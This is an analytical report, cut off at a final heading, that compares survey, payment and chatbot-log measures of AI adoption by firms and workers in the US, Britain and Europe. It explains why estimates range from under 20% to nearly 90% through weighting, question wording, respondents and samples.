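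For spring 2025, the two British surveys imply an adoption rate between 18% and 25% for firms with 10 or more employees, which is close to the EU's 2025 average of 20%. The ONS's higher figure for Britain, 35%, is from June 2026, so comparing it with the EU average overstates Britain's lead. Denmark (42.0%) and Finland (37.8%) were already above that 35% in 2025, so comparing them with Britain in the same year would widen the gap.

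Official figures show higher AI use in Britain than in the United States among both the smallest and the largest firms. In June 2026, 49% of British firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 40.7% of American ones in the months to early October. But two studies cited by the ONS, which put similar questions to both countries, find higher use in the United States. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 78% of American firms and 71% of British ones used AI. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43% of American workers and around 36% of British workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026.

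The most likely reason for the reversal is that the official surveys ask different questions. The US survey asks about use in the past two weeks and counts "don't know" as "no". The ONS gives respondents a list of technologies, which may remind managers of an image generator or forecasting tool they would not think of if asked only about "AI". An eight-point gap between two countries' official rates is therefore weak evidence that one is ahead, and so is the much larger gap between Denmark and the US.

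The ranking of industries varies less across surveys than the ranking of countries. Information and communication is at or near the top in both British surveys, at 58% and 61%, as it is in the US. Construction was far behind in the ONS survey, at 13%, and tied for last in the early US data.

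## What do workers and executives report about their use of AI?

In May 2026, 45% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI for their jobs, according to the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. At about the same time, only 20% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in any business function. The RPS figure is a share of workers rather than firms, and it includes people who use AI without their employer's knowledge.

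### The Real-Time Population Survey

The RPS began in April 2020 and has asked about generative AI since August 2024. It takes many of its employment questions word for word from the Current Population Survey, the main official household survey of employment, so the economists can weight their respondents to match the official data and check their results against it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 covered nearly 14,000 workers. That is about 3,500 workers a wave, or roughly 5,000 respondents including people without jobs.

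Respondents first read a definition of generative AI that gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those with jobs then answer yes or no to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The economists modelled it on a question about computers that official surveys asked between 1984 and 2003. It sets no minimum and no time period, so someone who opens a chatbot every few months can say yes. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give these results:

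| Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 31.0% | 32.7% | 35.1% | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% |

Use was no higher at the start of 2025 than in the first wave, but it rose by 10 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The latest quarterly increase, 1.8 points, was the smallest since early 2025. With 3,500 workers in each wave, sampling error alone could easily change the difference between two waves by a point or more, so the smaller increase is not yet evidence of a slowdown.

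The respondents come from an online panel of people who signed up to answer surveys. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few older workers, but not for panel members being keener on new software than other people of the same age and education. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to think this bias is small. The RPS closely matches government surveys on hours, earnings, job tenure and working from home, although its sampling did not target any of these. Its estimate of ChatGPT use was also close to one from a survey that recruited people from randomly chosen addresses and included those without internet access. The economists consider their AI figures a lower bound, because some workers don't notice AI built into a search engine or other software.

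The national rate combines occupations with very different rates of AI use. According to the St. Louis Fed, 85% of information security analysts use AI at work, compared with 10% of licensed practical and vocational nurses and 8% of receptionists and information clerks. Still, in more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI.

### Surveys with random samples

The polling company Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so people cannot volunteer for it. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026), Gallup economist Makridis gives a newer reason to prefer this method: AI models can now complete online surveys and pass the checks meant to catch fake respondents.

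Gallup tells employees that AI means a computer doing or enhancing "a task that is normally performed by a person", which is much broader than generative AI. It then asks "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", with seven possible answers from daily to never. In August 2026, 16% of US employees said they used AI daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A year earlier, the figures were 10%, 23% and 45% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*, 2025).

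Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could follow individuals from one wave to the next. Of those who used AI occasionally, 28% had become frequent users by the next wave, while 17.5% had stopped or used it no more than once a year. Among frequent users, 7% had stopped or dropped to that level. Makridis concludes that few people started using AI after mid-2025 and that growth came from occasional users becoming frequent ones.

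That conclusion seems too strong. Between the second quarter of 2025 and August 2026, the share of frequent users rose from 19% to 32%, and the share using AI at all rose from 40% to 53%. Both rose by 13 points, so the share of occasional users stayed at 21%. Occasional users who became frequent users must therefore have been replaced by people who had not been using AI.

Senior people use AI most. In early 2026, more than 40% of senior leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with just over 20% of employees who didn't manage anyone. The gap by household income was similar, with rates of 46% for incomes of $180,000 or more and 19% for those below $48,000.

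Gallup also asks employees whether their employer has integrated AI, and 49% said yes in August. This is a share of employees, so it is closer to an employment-weighted rate, although Gallup's website at one point describes it as 49% of organisations. The figure also depends on whether employees know what their employer has done. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that one in five were unsure in the second quarter.

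The Pew Research Center, which also recruits its panel at random, has published two quite different figures for AI use at work. *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025) reports that 21% of workers in September 2025 said at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16% about a year before. Five months later, 38% of employed adults reported using chatbots for tasks at work, according to *Americans and AI* (2026). Most of the difference probably comes from the wording, since a worker who occasionally asks a chatbot a question may not think of any work as "done with AI".

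In March 2026, a U.S. Census Bureau household survey asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks, such as writing, coding or searching for information. About 55% had, according to the Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But 30% of these users had not used it in the past week, and only 24% had used it every day. That works out to about 38% of all workers using AI in a given week and 13% using it daily.

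| Survey of US workers | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues (RPS) | Q2 2026 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45% yes |
| Gallup | August 2026 | "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role" | 53% at least a few times a year; 32% at least a few times a week |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Use of AI on the job for any of 11 tasks | 55% ever; about 38% in the past week |
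| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Use of chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Pew Research Center | September 2025 | How much of their work is done with AI | 21% at least some |

The surveys from early 2026 agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Pew's figure for chatbot use and the Census figure for use in the past week are both about 38%. The RPS figure for that quarter was 43%, possibly because its question is looser. About two in five American workers were therefore using AI at work by early 2026, though many only occasionally.

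### The gap between the US and Europe

In January and February 2026, Bick and colleagues asked the RPS question of about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries. In the US, 43% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the six European countries. Rates in Europe ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK, with Germany, France, Sweden and the Netherlands in between. American users also spent more of their working time using AI, so the gap in hours of use was even wider.

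In surveys with similar questions, US firms also report more AI use than EU firms. In early 2025, 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 4% of EU firms. Among the European countries with data, only Sweden and Austria had higher rates than the US.

The economists estimated how much of the gap among workers would remain if Europeans had the same mix of ages, education, occupations, industries and employer sizes as Americans. Differences in these characteristics explained 55% of the gap on average, with jobs and employers mattering more than age and education. Adding differences in whether employers encouraged staff to use AI explained nearly all of the gap. Workers whose employers encouraged AI use or provided the tools were much more likely to use it, but training made no clear difference.

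This does not prove that encouragement causes adoption, since managers may encourage AI because it already suits the work or because their staff have already started using it. But much the same AI models were available in all seven countries, so differences in the work people do and in how firms are run are much more likely to explain the gap than differences in what AI can do.

The economists had also run the survey in May and June 2025, with about 5,000 workers per country. Between the two rounds, the rate rose by 3.6 points in the US but by 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. The 11-point gap between the US and Europe is hard to dismiss, but a change of two or three points could come from the choice of panel. The first round implies that about 39% of American workers used generative AI in mid-2025, while the regular RPS found 35% in the same quarter. That difference is too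 large to be chance. The seven-country survey excluded people absent from work and included a few slightly older ones, but this seems unlikely to explain four points.

### Executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed their nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 through existing business panels. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run the American panel, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, since 2014, and about 1,000 firms respond each month. The Bank of England runs the British panel, the Bundesbank runs the German one, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. According to Allen's Federal Reserve note, as of April 2026 the Atlanta Fed had asked its panel about AI adoption only once, in November 2025.

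The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and do not pay them. About 70% of American respondents, and around 90% in the other countries, are chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers. The researchers wanted people who knew about the whole firm, and a central bank's name probably helps persuade them to answer.

Executives chose from a list of technologies that ranged from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles. On average, 69% of firms used at least one. The most common was text generation with large language models (41%), followed by data processing with machine learning and visual content creation (around 30% each).

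| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on employment in past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| No effect on productivity in past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected effect on productivity in next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

Large firms are heavily overrepresented, at least in the US. According to Bick and colleagues, about 30% of firms in the Atlanta Fed's panel have 100 or more employees, compared with about 2% of all US firms. They also note that the 78% is weighted by employment and falls to 69% without weights.

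The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Most used it less than that, as 28% did not use it at all and another 41% used it for an hour or less. The 7% who used it for more than five hours raised the average. In the UK, the only country with an earlier survey, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, and the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%.

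About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. This figure includes executives at firms that don't use AI. If all the reported productivity effects came from firms using AI, about 16% of those firms reported one. The average productivity gain across all firms was 0.29% over the three years, and the average effect on employment was close to zero.

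The adoption rate in the British government's survey was 32%, less than half the 71% in the Bank of England's panel. The results for productivity were much closer, with about 16% of all businesses in the government survey reporting a gain and 11% of firms in the Bank's panel reporting any effect. The extra adopters in the Bank's panel apparently include many firms where AI has changed little.

Executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that it will raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. British and American executives expect the largest job losses, of 1.4% and 1.2%. In the UK, about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expect employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

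The executives' overall forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain over three years is less than half a percent a year, which is far from transformative. But the survey was not designed to pick up transformative expectations. Its highest answer was a gain of more than 5%, and the researchers counted every such answer as 7.5%, whether the executive expected a gain of 6% or a doubling of output per worker. If the 12% of executives who chose this answer actually expected 20% on average, the overall forecast would be about 2.9%. Even so, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity.

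The same executives probably underestimated future adoption. They expected 75% of firms to use AI within three years, only six percentage points more than already did, even though the British rate had just risen by ten points in less than a year. Executives on these panels have predicted their own sales and employment well a year ahead, but that is weak evidence that they can predict a technology that most of them use for an hour a week or less.

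*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of nearly 750 American finance executives. More than half of firms had invested in AI by the end of 2025, and 42% of the rest considered the technology too immature. Executives put the average gain in labour productivity in 2025 at 1.8%, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a smaller gain, from about 0.4% in manufacturing and low-skill services to 0.8% in high-skill services and finance. The researchers think revenue may lag behind real improvements. Executives could also be overestimating the gains. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

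### Consultancies' surveys

The highest adoption rates come from surveys by consultancies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 89% of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in 97 countries in May and June 2026 said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The figure was 88% a year earlier, so this measure has little room left to grow. A newer measure, the share who said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, has more room and rose from 38% to 44%.

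McKinsey recruits respondents for its online, English-language surveys through a panel that executives and professionals apply to join. Members get an early look at the findings, invitations to webcasts and access to a private LinkedIn group. Yotzov and colleagues describe McKinsey's 2025 survey as a paid internet survey and warn that people may pose as executives in such surveys. But McKinsey's sign-up page mentions no cash, so a more likely problem is that these rewards appeal most to people already interested in new technology and management.

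The respondents are also unusually senior and work for unusually large organisations. Of those who used AI in their own role and answered a question about its effects, 44% were top executives and 28% were other executives or senior managers. About 36% of all respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which stops countries with many respondents from dominating the results but does not make the sample resemble the world's firms. The 89% is best read as the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations use AI.

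Changes over time are more informative, because McKinsey recruits in much the same way each year. The results for the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026 matched those of the full sample. In both years, about 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. Other consultancies ask vaguer questions and get more positive answers. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76% of 2,145 senior leaders said AI was delivering meaningful business value, up 12 points in one quarter. Few technologies could change businesses that quickly, and respondents can interpret "meaningful value" much more optimistically than profit.

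McKinsey's respondents have also been poor at predicting job cuts. In 2025, 32% of those at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, but the share expecting cuts over the following year rose to 39%.

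## Why do surveys report adoption rates from under 20 percent to nearly 90 percent?

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI (BTOS), 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs (RPS), and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI (the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives). Allen compared these figures in the Federal Reserve note of April 2026. McKinsey's figure is higher still, at 89%. In an earlier Federal Reserve note, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed 16 surveys and found that rates of AI use at work already ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024.

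Allen thinks the main reason is probably that the surveys sample different firms and count different units, and that wording, respondents' knowledge and their wish to look up to date matter less. The published figures are detailed enough to test this explanation, and it fits some pairs of surveys better than others.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Large firms use AI more and employ most workers, so the same survey answers give a higher adoption rate when firms are weighted by number of employees than when they are counted equally.

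| Employees | Share of firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | about 23% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The rates of use are Willison's averages of the six BTOS waves ending in early October 2026, with the four smallest size classes merged into one. The other two columns are from Allen. Multiplying each rate by the share of firms gives

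0.95 × 23% + 0.026 × 27.9% + 0.015 × 33.5% + 0.009 × 40.7% = 23.4%,

which is almost exactly the published average for those waves. Multiplying by the share of employment gives

0.266 × 23% + 0.076 × 27.9% + 0.097 × 33.5% + 0.562 × 40.7% = 34.4%.

The rate rises by 11 points even though no firm changed its answer. Firms with 250 or more employees contribute 0.4 points to the first total and 23 points to the second.

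The true employment-weighted rate for October is probably higher than 34%, because the bottom row gives a firm with 300 employees the same weight as one with 300,000. In the winter of 2025–26, about 30% of firms in the largest class used AI, so this method would have given at most about 27% overall, but Bonney and colleagues at the Census Bureau got 32%. A similar correction would put the October figure near 40%.

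No fixed factor converts a share of firms into an employment-weighted rate. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that weighting by employment tripled the rate in the Bureau's 2018 business survey, from just under 6% to just over 18%. Most very large firms already used some AI then, but hardly any small ones did. In February 2024, weighting less than doubled the BTOS rate, from 5.4% to about 9%, according to Yotzov and colleagues. The ratio was about the same two years later.

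### How much of the gap this explains

Weighting by employment raises the BTOS figure for late 2025 from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between the BTOS figure and the 78% figure from executives.

The calculation can also start from the executives' answers. Without weights, 69.4% of the firms in their survey used AI. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27.4% of the sample but account for 56.2% of national employment. If x is the rate among firms below that size and y is the rate among the rest, then

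0.726x + 0.274y = 69.4%

0.438x + 0.562y = 78%.

The solution is about 61% for the smaller firms and 91% for the larger ones. The second figure is close to McKinsey's 89%, which also describes mostly large organisations. Fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, so a firm-weighted rate from the executive survey would also be about 61%, or less if the very smallest firms lag behind. This estimate is rough because it puts all firms below 250 employees in one group and assumes that the survey's weights match national employment. With both surveys weighted by firm, the rates are 18% and 61%, so most of the gap again remains.

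Changing what the question covers changes the reported adoption rate at least as much as weighting does, so weighting is not the main reason the BTOS and the executive survey disagree.

| Measure, winter 2025–26 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in a business function, each firm counting once (BTOS) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI for tasks, weighted by employment (BTOS supplement) | 41% |
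| Firms using large language models, weighted by employment (executives) | 54% |
| Firms using any listed AI technology, weighted by employment (executives) | 78% |

The two surveys' most comparable figures are the 41% for workers' tasks and the 54% for language models. Both are weighted by employment and mostly concern generative AI, and they differ by only 13 percentage points.

The RPS helps to show which end of the range is more accurate. If 41% of workers use AI for their jobs, and all of them work at firms that use AI, those firms must employ at least 41% of workers. The BTOS figure of 32% is below that minimum. The RPS also covers government employees, whom the BTOS mostly leaves out, but there are too few of them to explain the gap. The 78% figure would mean that about half the staff of the average AI-using firm use AI themselves, which is believable. So the BTOS must be missing many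 firms where somebody uses AI. Arguably, though, some of these firms shouldn't count as adopters, such as one where a single accountant consults a chatbot.

### What counts as using AI

The clearest evidence that phrasing matters is the Census Bureau's change of wording in November 2025, which raised the reported rate from about 10% to 17% almost immediately. Phrasing also mattered in the supplement the Bureau ran that winter, where Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least one firm in twenty therefore had staff working with AI but did not count this as the business using it. Some other firms used AI in a business function but not in any worker's tasks.

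Allen suggests that firms used to the old, narrower question might still take the new one to be about substantial use. That could have been true at first, but it doesn't seem to have lasted. Most firms in the new sample of summer 2026 had presumably never answered the old question, and the adoption rate hardly changed when they replaced the previous sample.

Asking about a list of technologies, as the EU and executive surveys do, also seems to raise reported adoption. The Bureau's first supplement (December 2023 to February 2024) listed 18 technologies, and its second listed 15 business functions. Both gave higher rates than the standard question, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). But the supplements also asked about the previous six months instead of the previous two weeks, so the higher rates can't be attributed to the lists alone.

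The effect of the period a survey asks about is easier to see for individuals. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day. In an Italian survey of April 2024 by Gambacorta and colleagues, which Bick and colleagues cite, 36.7% of adults had used AI in the past year and 20.1% in the past month. The Italian figures include use outside work. Asking about the past year instead of the past month nearly doubled the rate, because many people at that time had tried AI once or twice and then stopped.

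The definition of AI matters most in the executive survey, where 54% of firms use language models and 78% use at least one technology on the list. The 24-point gap consists of firms that use only the other technologies, some of which are many years older than ChatGPT. Treating the 78% as a measure of chatbot adoption therefore overestimates it by 24 points.

A survey's definition of AI use can also change from year to year. In 2025 the EU survey added an eighth technology to its list, the generation of pictures, video and sound. A firm that used AI only for this counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. The new category was the second most common in 2025, so some of that year's rise in the EU rate, from 13.5% to 20.0%, may be due to the longer list. Bick and colleagues point out that these tools had improved greatly over the year and that far fewer firms may have been using them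 in early 2024. If so, most of the rise came from more firms using AI.

### Predicting the American rate from European data

Before the Bureau changed its question, Bick and colleagues could use the EU survey to estimate what a broader question would find. That survey asks firms whether they use AI at all and then what they use it for, which gives each country one rate for any purpose and one for production only. The any-purpose rate is on average five times the production rate, and countries that are high on one tend to be high on the other (correlation 0.86). Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organising business processes, according to the St. Louis Fed.

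In early 2025, about 7% of American firms told the Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. A European country with that rate would be expected to have about 34% of its firms using AI for some purpose, roughly the same as the Netherlands. When the Bureau began asking in November 2025 whether firms used AI in any business function, 17% said they did.

The error is larger with later data. By October 2025 the production rate had risen to 10%, from which the same method predicts 45.4%. This second prediction is an extrapolation, because no European country had a production rate that high (Sweden's was the highest, at 9%). Still, predictions of 34% for the spring and 45% for the autumn are much too high if the actual rate is 17%.

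Bick and colleagues conclude that the new American question probably still undercounts AI use compared with the European one. The EU survey lists technologies, asks about current use without a two-week limit, and is addressed to the person in charge of the firm's technology, but they cannot say how much each of these differences contributes. The EU survey also leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, though leaving them out of the BTOS as well makes little difference.

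The prediction may also have been too high. It assumes that American firms understood "producing goods or services" as European firms understood "production or service processes". The European questionnaire illustrates its phrase with predictive maintenance, defect detection, drones and assembly robots. The American question gave no such examples, so an advertising agency could reasonably have said that it used a chatbot to produce its services.

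The Bureau's winter supplement suggests that many firms did read it this way. The Bureau asked AI-using firms about 15 functions. IT was the third most common, at 41%, and production was among the least common, according to a summary by Bonney and colleagues. So fewer than 41% of AI users, or about 7% of all firms, used AI in production, and probably far fewer. Yet 10% of firms had said yes to the old question a few weeks earlier. Some of them must have been counting uses that fall under marketing or administration in the European survey.

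If so, the American 7% already included some broader uses, and multiplying it by a European ratio counted some of them twice. Their inclusion would also weaken the comparison between 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms using AI in production, which is the main evidence from firms that the US is ahead. The comparison of workers does not have this problem, because Bick and colleagues asked the same question everywhere.

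### Who answers

Yotzov and colleagues think the BTOS reports such low AI use partly because its respondents are typically not executives and may not know what the rest of the firm is doing. Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about this. Respondents can answer that they don't know, and 10–11% did in late 2025. If all their firms had been using AI, the rate would have been about 29% instead of 18%. Those firms are larger than average, so the employment-weighted rate could rise more, but it would not reach 78% unless many other respondents had wrongly answered no.

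Germany provides a better test because the EU survey there goes to the firm's senior technology manager, who should know whether the firm uses AI, and its list of technologies is much like the one in the executive survey. It found that 26% of German firms used AI in early 2025, while Yotzov and colleagues' executive survey found 65% in January 2026. The executive figure is weighted by employment and is almost a year newer, which accounts for some of the difference. But Bick and colleagues found large gaps for every technology that appears on both lists, and poorly informed respondents can't be the reason.

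They suggest two other explanations. The American executive panel, at least, overrepresents large firms. Executives are also asked about their own use of AI before their firm's, which may lead them to count their own use as the firm's. Consistent with this, 72% of executives across the four countries used AI themselves in a typical week, and 69% of firms used AI. An executive who spends ten minutes a week with a chatbot can truthfully report that the firm uses text generation, while the head of IT, thinking of the systems the firm has bought, says no. Asking half the panel the questions in the opposite order would show how much the order affects their answers.

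Surveys of workers and surveys of firms also disagree because some employees use AI without permission. Early surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 found a fair amount of such use. Allen doubts this is still a major cause, because executives now report such high rates themselves. But unsanctioned use is mostly of chatbots, so the relevant rate from executives is the 54% for language models. If 41% of workers use generative AI and all of them are at those firms, then three-quarters of the staff there must use it. That seems too high for an economy full of shops, hospitals and building sites. Either executives still don't know about some of the use in their firms, or they know and don't count it.

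*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) concludes that informal use of AI can be widespread and still have little effect on productivity if the firm has not invested in it or reorganised around it. A survey that misses informal use may therefore be more useful for forecasting AI's economic impact than its low adoption rate suggests.

The St. Louis Fed argues that the gap between workers and firms was mostly an artifact of the old BTOS question. In Europe, where the firm survey covers all purposes, the share of workers using AI is on average only four percentage points above the share of firms. That agreement is partly luck, because one figure counts workers and the other counts each firm once, regardless of size. Weighting the European firms by employment would raise their rate, perhaps well above the workers'. The two kinds of survey do rank countries similarly, with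 a correlation of 0.73 across 33 countries.

Three other possible causes seem to matter less.

Surveys of executives that use paid panels risk including impostors. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), whom Yotzov and colleagues cite, found that impostors can make up more than 80% of respondents when a paid online survey is limited to a rare kind of person. Impostors could affect some commercial surveys, but they can't explain the 78%, which comes from unpaid executives whose identities have been checked. Of the four executive panels, only the Australian one is not described as unpaid, and it had the lowest adoption rate. The worker surveys by Bick and colleagues do use a commercial panel, which costs $1.74 to $3.89 per response, but people are less tempted to pretend to have a job than to pretend to run a company.

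Non-response is harder to rule out, since about nine in ten businesses do not respond to the BTOS. But non-response alone could make a true rate of 78% show up as 32% only if firms using AI replied about one-seventh as often as other firms. The BTOS is a general survey about business conditions with a few questions on AI, so there is no obvious reason why AI users would avoid it. A bias of a few percentage points in either direction is quite possible.

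Allen thinks the pressure to look modern has probably changed how people answer surveys. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security and employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. Now senior managers may feel that they ought to be using AI. This would raise the adoption rate in the executive survey, though no one has measured by how much. However, about nine in ten of the same executives said AI had done nothing for their firm's productivity, which suggests they were not exaggerating to impress a central bank.

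### Which source to use

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of the workforce that uses generative AI, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work. The executive survey gives an upper bound because it counts all of a firm's employees even if only one department uses AI.

| Question | Source | Latest figure |
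|---|---|---|
| What share of US firms use AI in their business? | BTOS | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
| What share of US workers are at firms that do? | BTOS, weighted by employment | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| What share of US workers use generative AI for their jobs? | RPS | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| What share of US workers, at most, have an employer with any AI in use? | Atlanta Fed executive survey | 78% (November 2025) |
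| How do EU countries compare with one another? | Eurostat | 20.0% on average (2025) |

The 25.0% and the 45% are both good measurements, and a forecaster can use either as long as they don't confuse the two. The RPS is the better starting point for estimating how much work people do with AI, because it includes follow-up questions about hours. The BTOS is better for judging whether firms regard AI as part of their business. A forecaster can't use McKinsey's 89% to answer any of the questions in the table.

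The safest way to measure the speed of adoption is to follow one survey over a period in which its question stayed the same. Even then, the result depends on whether growth is expressed in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate. Over roughly the year to autumn 2025, the BTOS rate rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, and the RPS rate by 9.7 points, or 31%, so growth was faster in the RPS by the first measure and in the BTOS by the second. A fairer comparison is the number of users for every 100 non-users. That rose from about 6 to 11 in the BTOS (a 76% increase), from 45 to 69 in the RPS (53%), and from 156 to 245 in the Bank of England's executive panel between early 2025 and the following winter (57%). On this measure, the growth rates are fairly similar, even though the adoption levels in these surveys range from 10% to 71%.

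## What do payment records and AI conversation logs add?

In September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards and bill-payment service paid for an AI product, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. The Census Bureau's rate for American firms was under 25% at about the same time. Ramp's figure comes from payment records, and AI companies publish statistics from logs of what people ask their models to do. Neither kind of record depends on how a manager understands a survey question, but each covers only one company's customers.

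### Firms that pay for AI

The Ramp AI Index counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product or service. Ramp identifies these payments from merchant names and from line items on receipts and invoices. Its sample of more than 85,000 firms is about four times the size of a BTOS wave. But the sample consists of firms that chose to run their spending through fairly new software, and such firms probably adopt other new software early too.

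The breakdown by size suggests that this matters a lot. Half of Ramp's small businesses paid for AI in September, about twice the BTOS rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees, so a shortage of small firms can't explain most of the gap between the two sources. Industries also rank differently. Information (79.9%) and finance (73.7%) lead in both sources, but health care is 13 points below the average on Ramp and three points above it in the BTOS. Manufacturing is five points above the average on Ramp but was about five points below it in the BTOS of November 2025.

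Another payment-based measure gives much lower figures. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that newer firms adopted AI fastest, yet even in the 2025 cohort only 10% had paid for an AI service within six months. The bank's measure is looser than Ramp's in one respect, because it counts a business as an adopter permanently after a single payment.

Ramp thinks its figures are probably too low, since they leave out free tools and employees who use personal accounts. They also leave out many firms that get Google's Gemini as part of their Google Workspace plan. The figures are surely too low for Ramp's customers, even if a few of them pay for subscriptions nobody uses, but that doesn't mean the national rate is above 55.9%.

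Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argued for nearly a year that the Census Bureau was undercounting AI use by asking only about its use in producing goods or services. The Bureau's test interviews partly supported this. In passages that Ramp quotes, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them, and others answered no before describing how they used AI in hiring, accounting or project management. But the new wording raised the Bureau's rate only to about 18%, while Ramp's was 46.6%. Kharazian attributes the difference to Ramp observing spending while the Bureau asks a question. But payment records miss firms that rely on free tools, so for the same set of firms they could easily give a lower rate than a good survey. The BTOS does seem to miss some users, but the gap is probably due more to the two sources covering different firms.

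Ramp's data are more useful for measuring growth. The number of firms paying for AI per 100 non-paying firms rose 63% in the year to September, from 78 to 127, similar to the increases in the surveys of firms and workers a year earlier. The timing within 2026 is harder to reconcile with the BTOS. Ramp's rate was already 56% in July, according to TechInformed, so it hardly moved over the summer, while the BTOS rate was rising fastest. Perhaps the newest adopters are small firms of a kind that rarely uses Ramp.

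The payment records also show that one AI company's growth may be a poor measure of growth in overall adoption. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 43.8%, while the share paying for any AI rose by nine points. Unless the sample changed a lot, most of Anthropic's new customers were already paying another AI provider. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares now add up to 84.4%, which is more than the share of firms paying for any AI, so at least 28% of firms must pay both.

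Spending varies far more than adoption. The median firm that pays for AI spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1% spends $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Spending can also grow more slowly than use. Some of Ramp's customers track their purchases of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. In the four weeks to 23 October, these firms' spending on tokens rose 8.9%, but the number of tokens they bought rose 37.1%, because prices fell.

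### From a conversation to a statistic

Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot to tighten a memo about shift changes. The AI company includes the conversation in a sample and removes details that could identify the manager. An AI model then matches the text to the closest task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. The company counts the conversations for each task and can attribute them to the occupations that list it. Because the text doesn't mention the manager's job, the model might well choose an editing task, and the conversation would be attributed to editors. The company can also total conversations by country or state and divide by population.

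Anthropic publishes the most detailed usage index of this kind. For its March 2026 report (Anthropic 2026), it sampled a week of February conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer website, and from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. It now samples continuously. Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts to label each conversation's task, its purpose and whether it succeeded, among other things (Anthropic 2026, January report).

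OpenAI classifies each message separately, using the previous ten as context, so a long conversation counts many times. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal accounts up to September 2026. It excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented.

### Work and delegation

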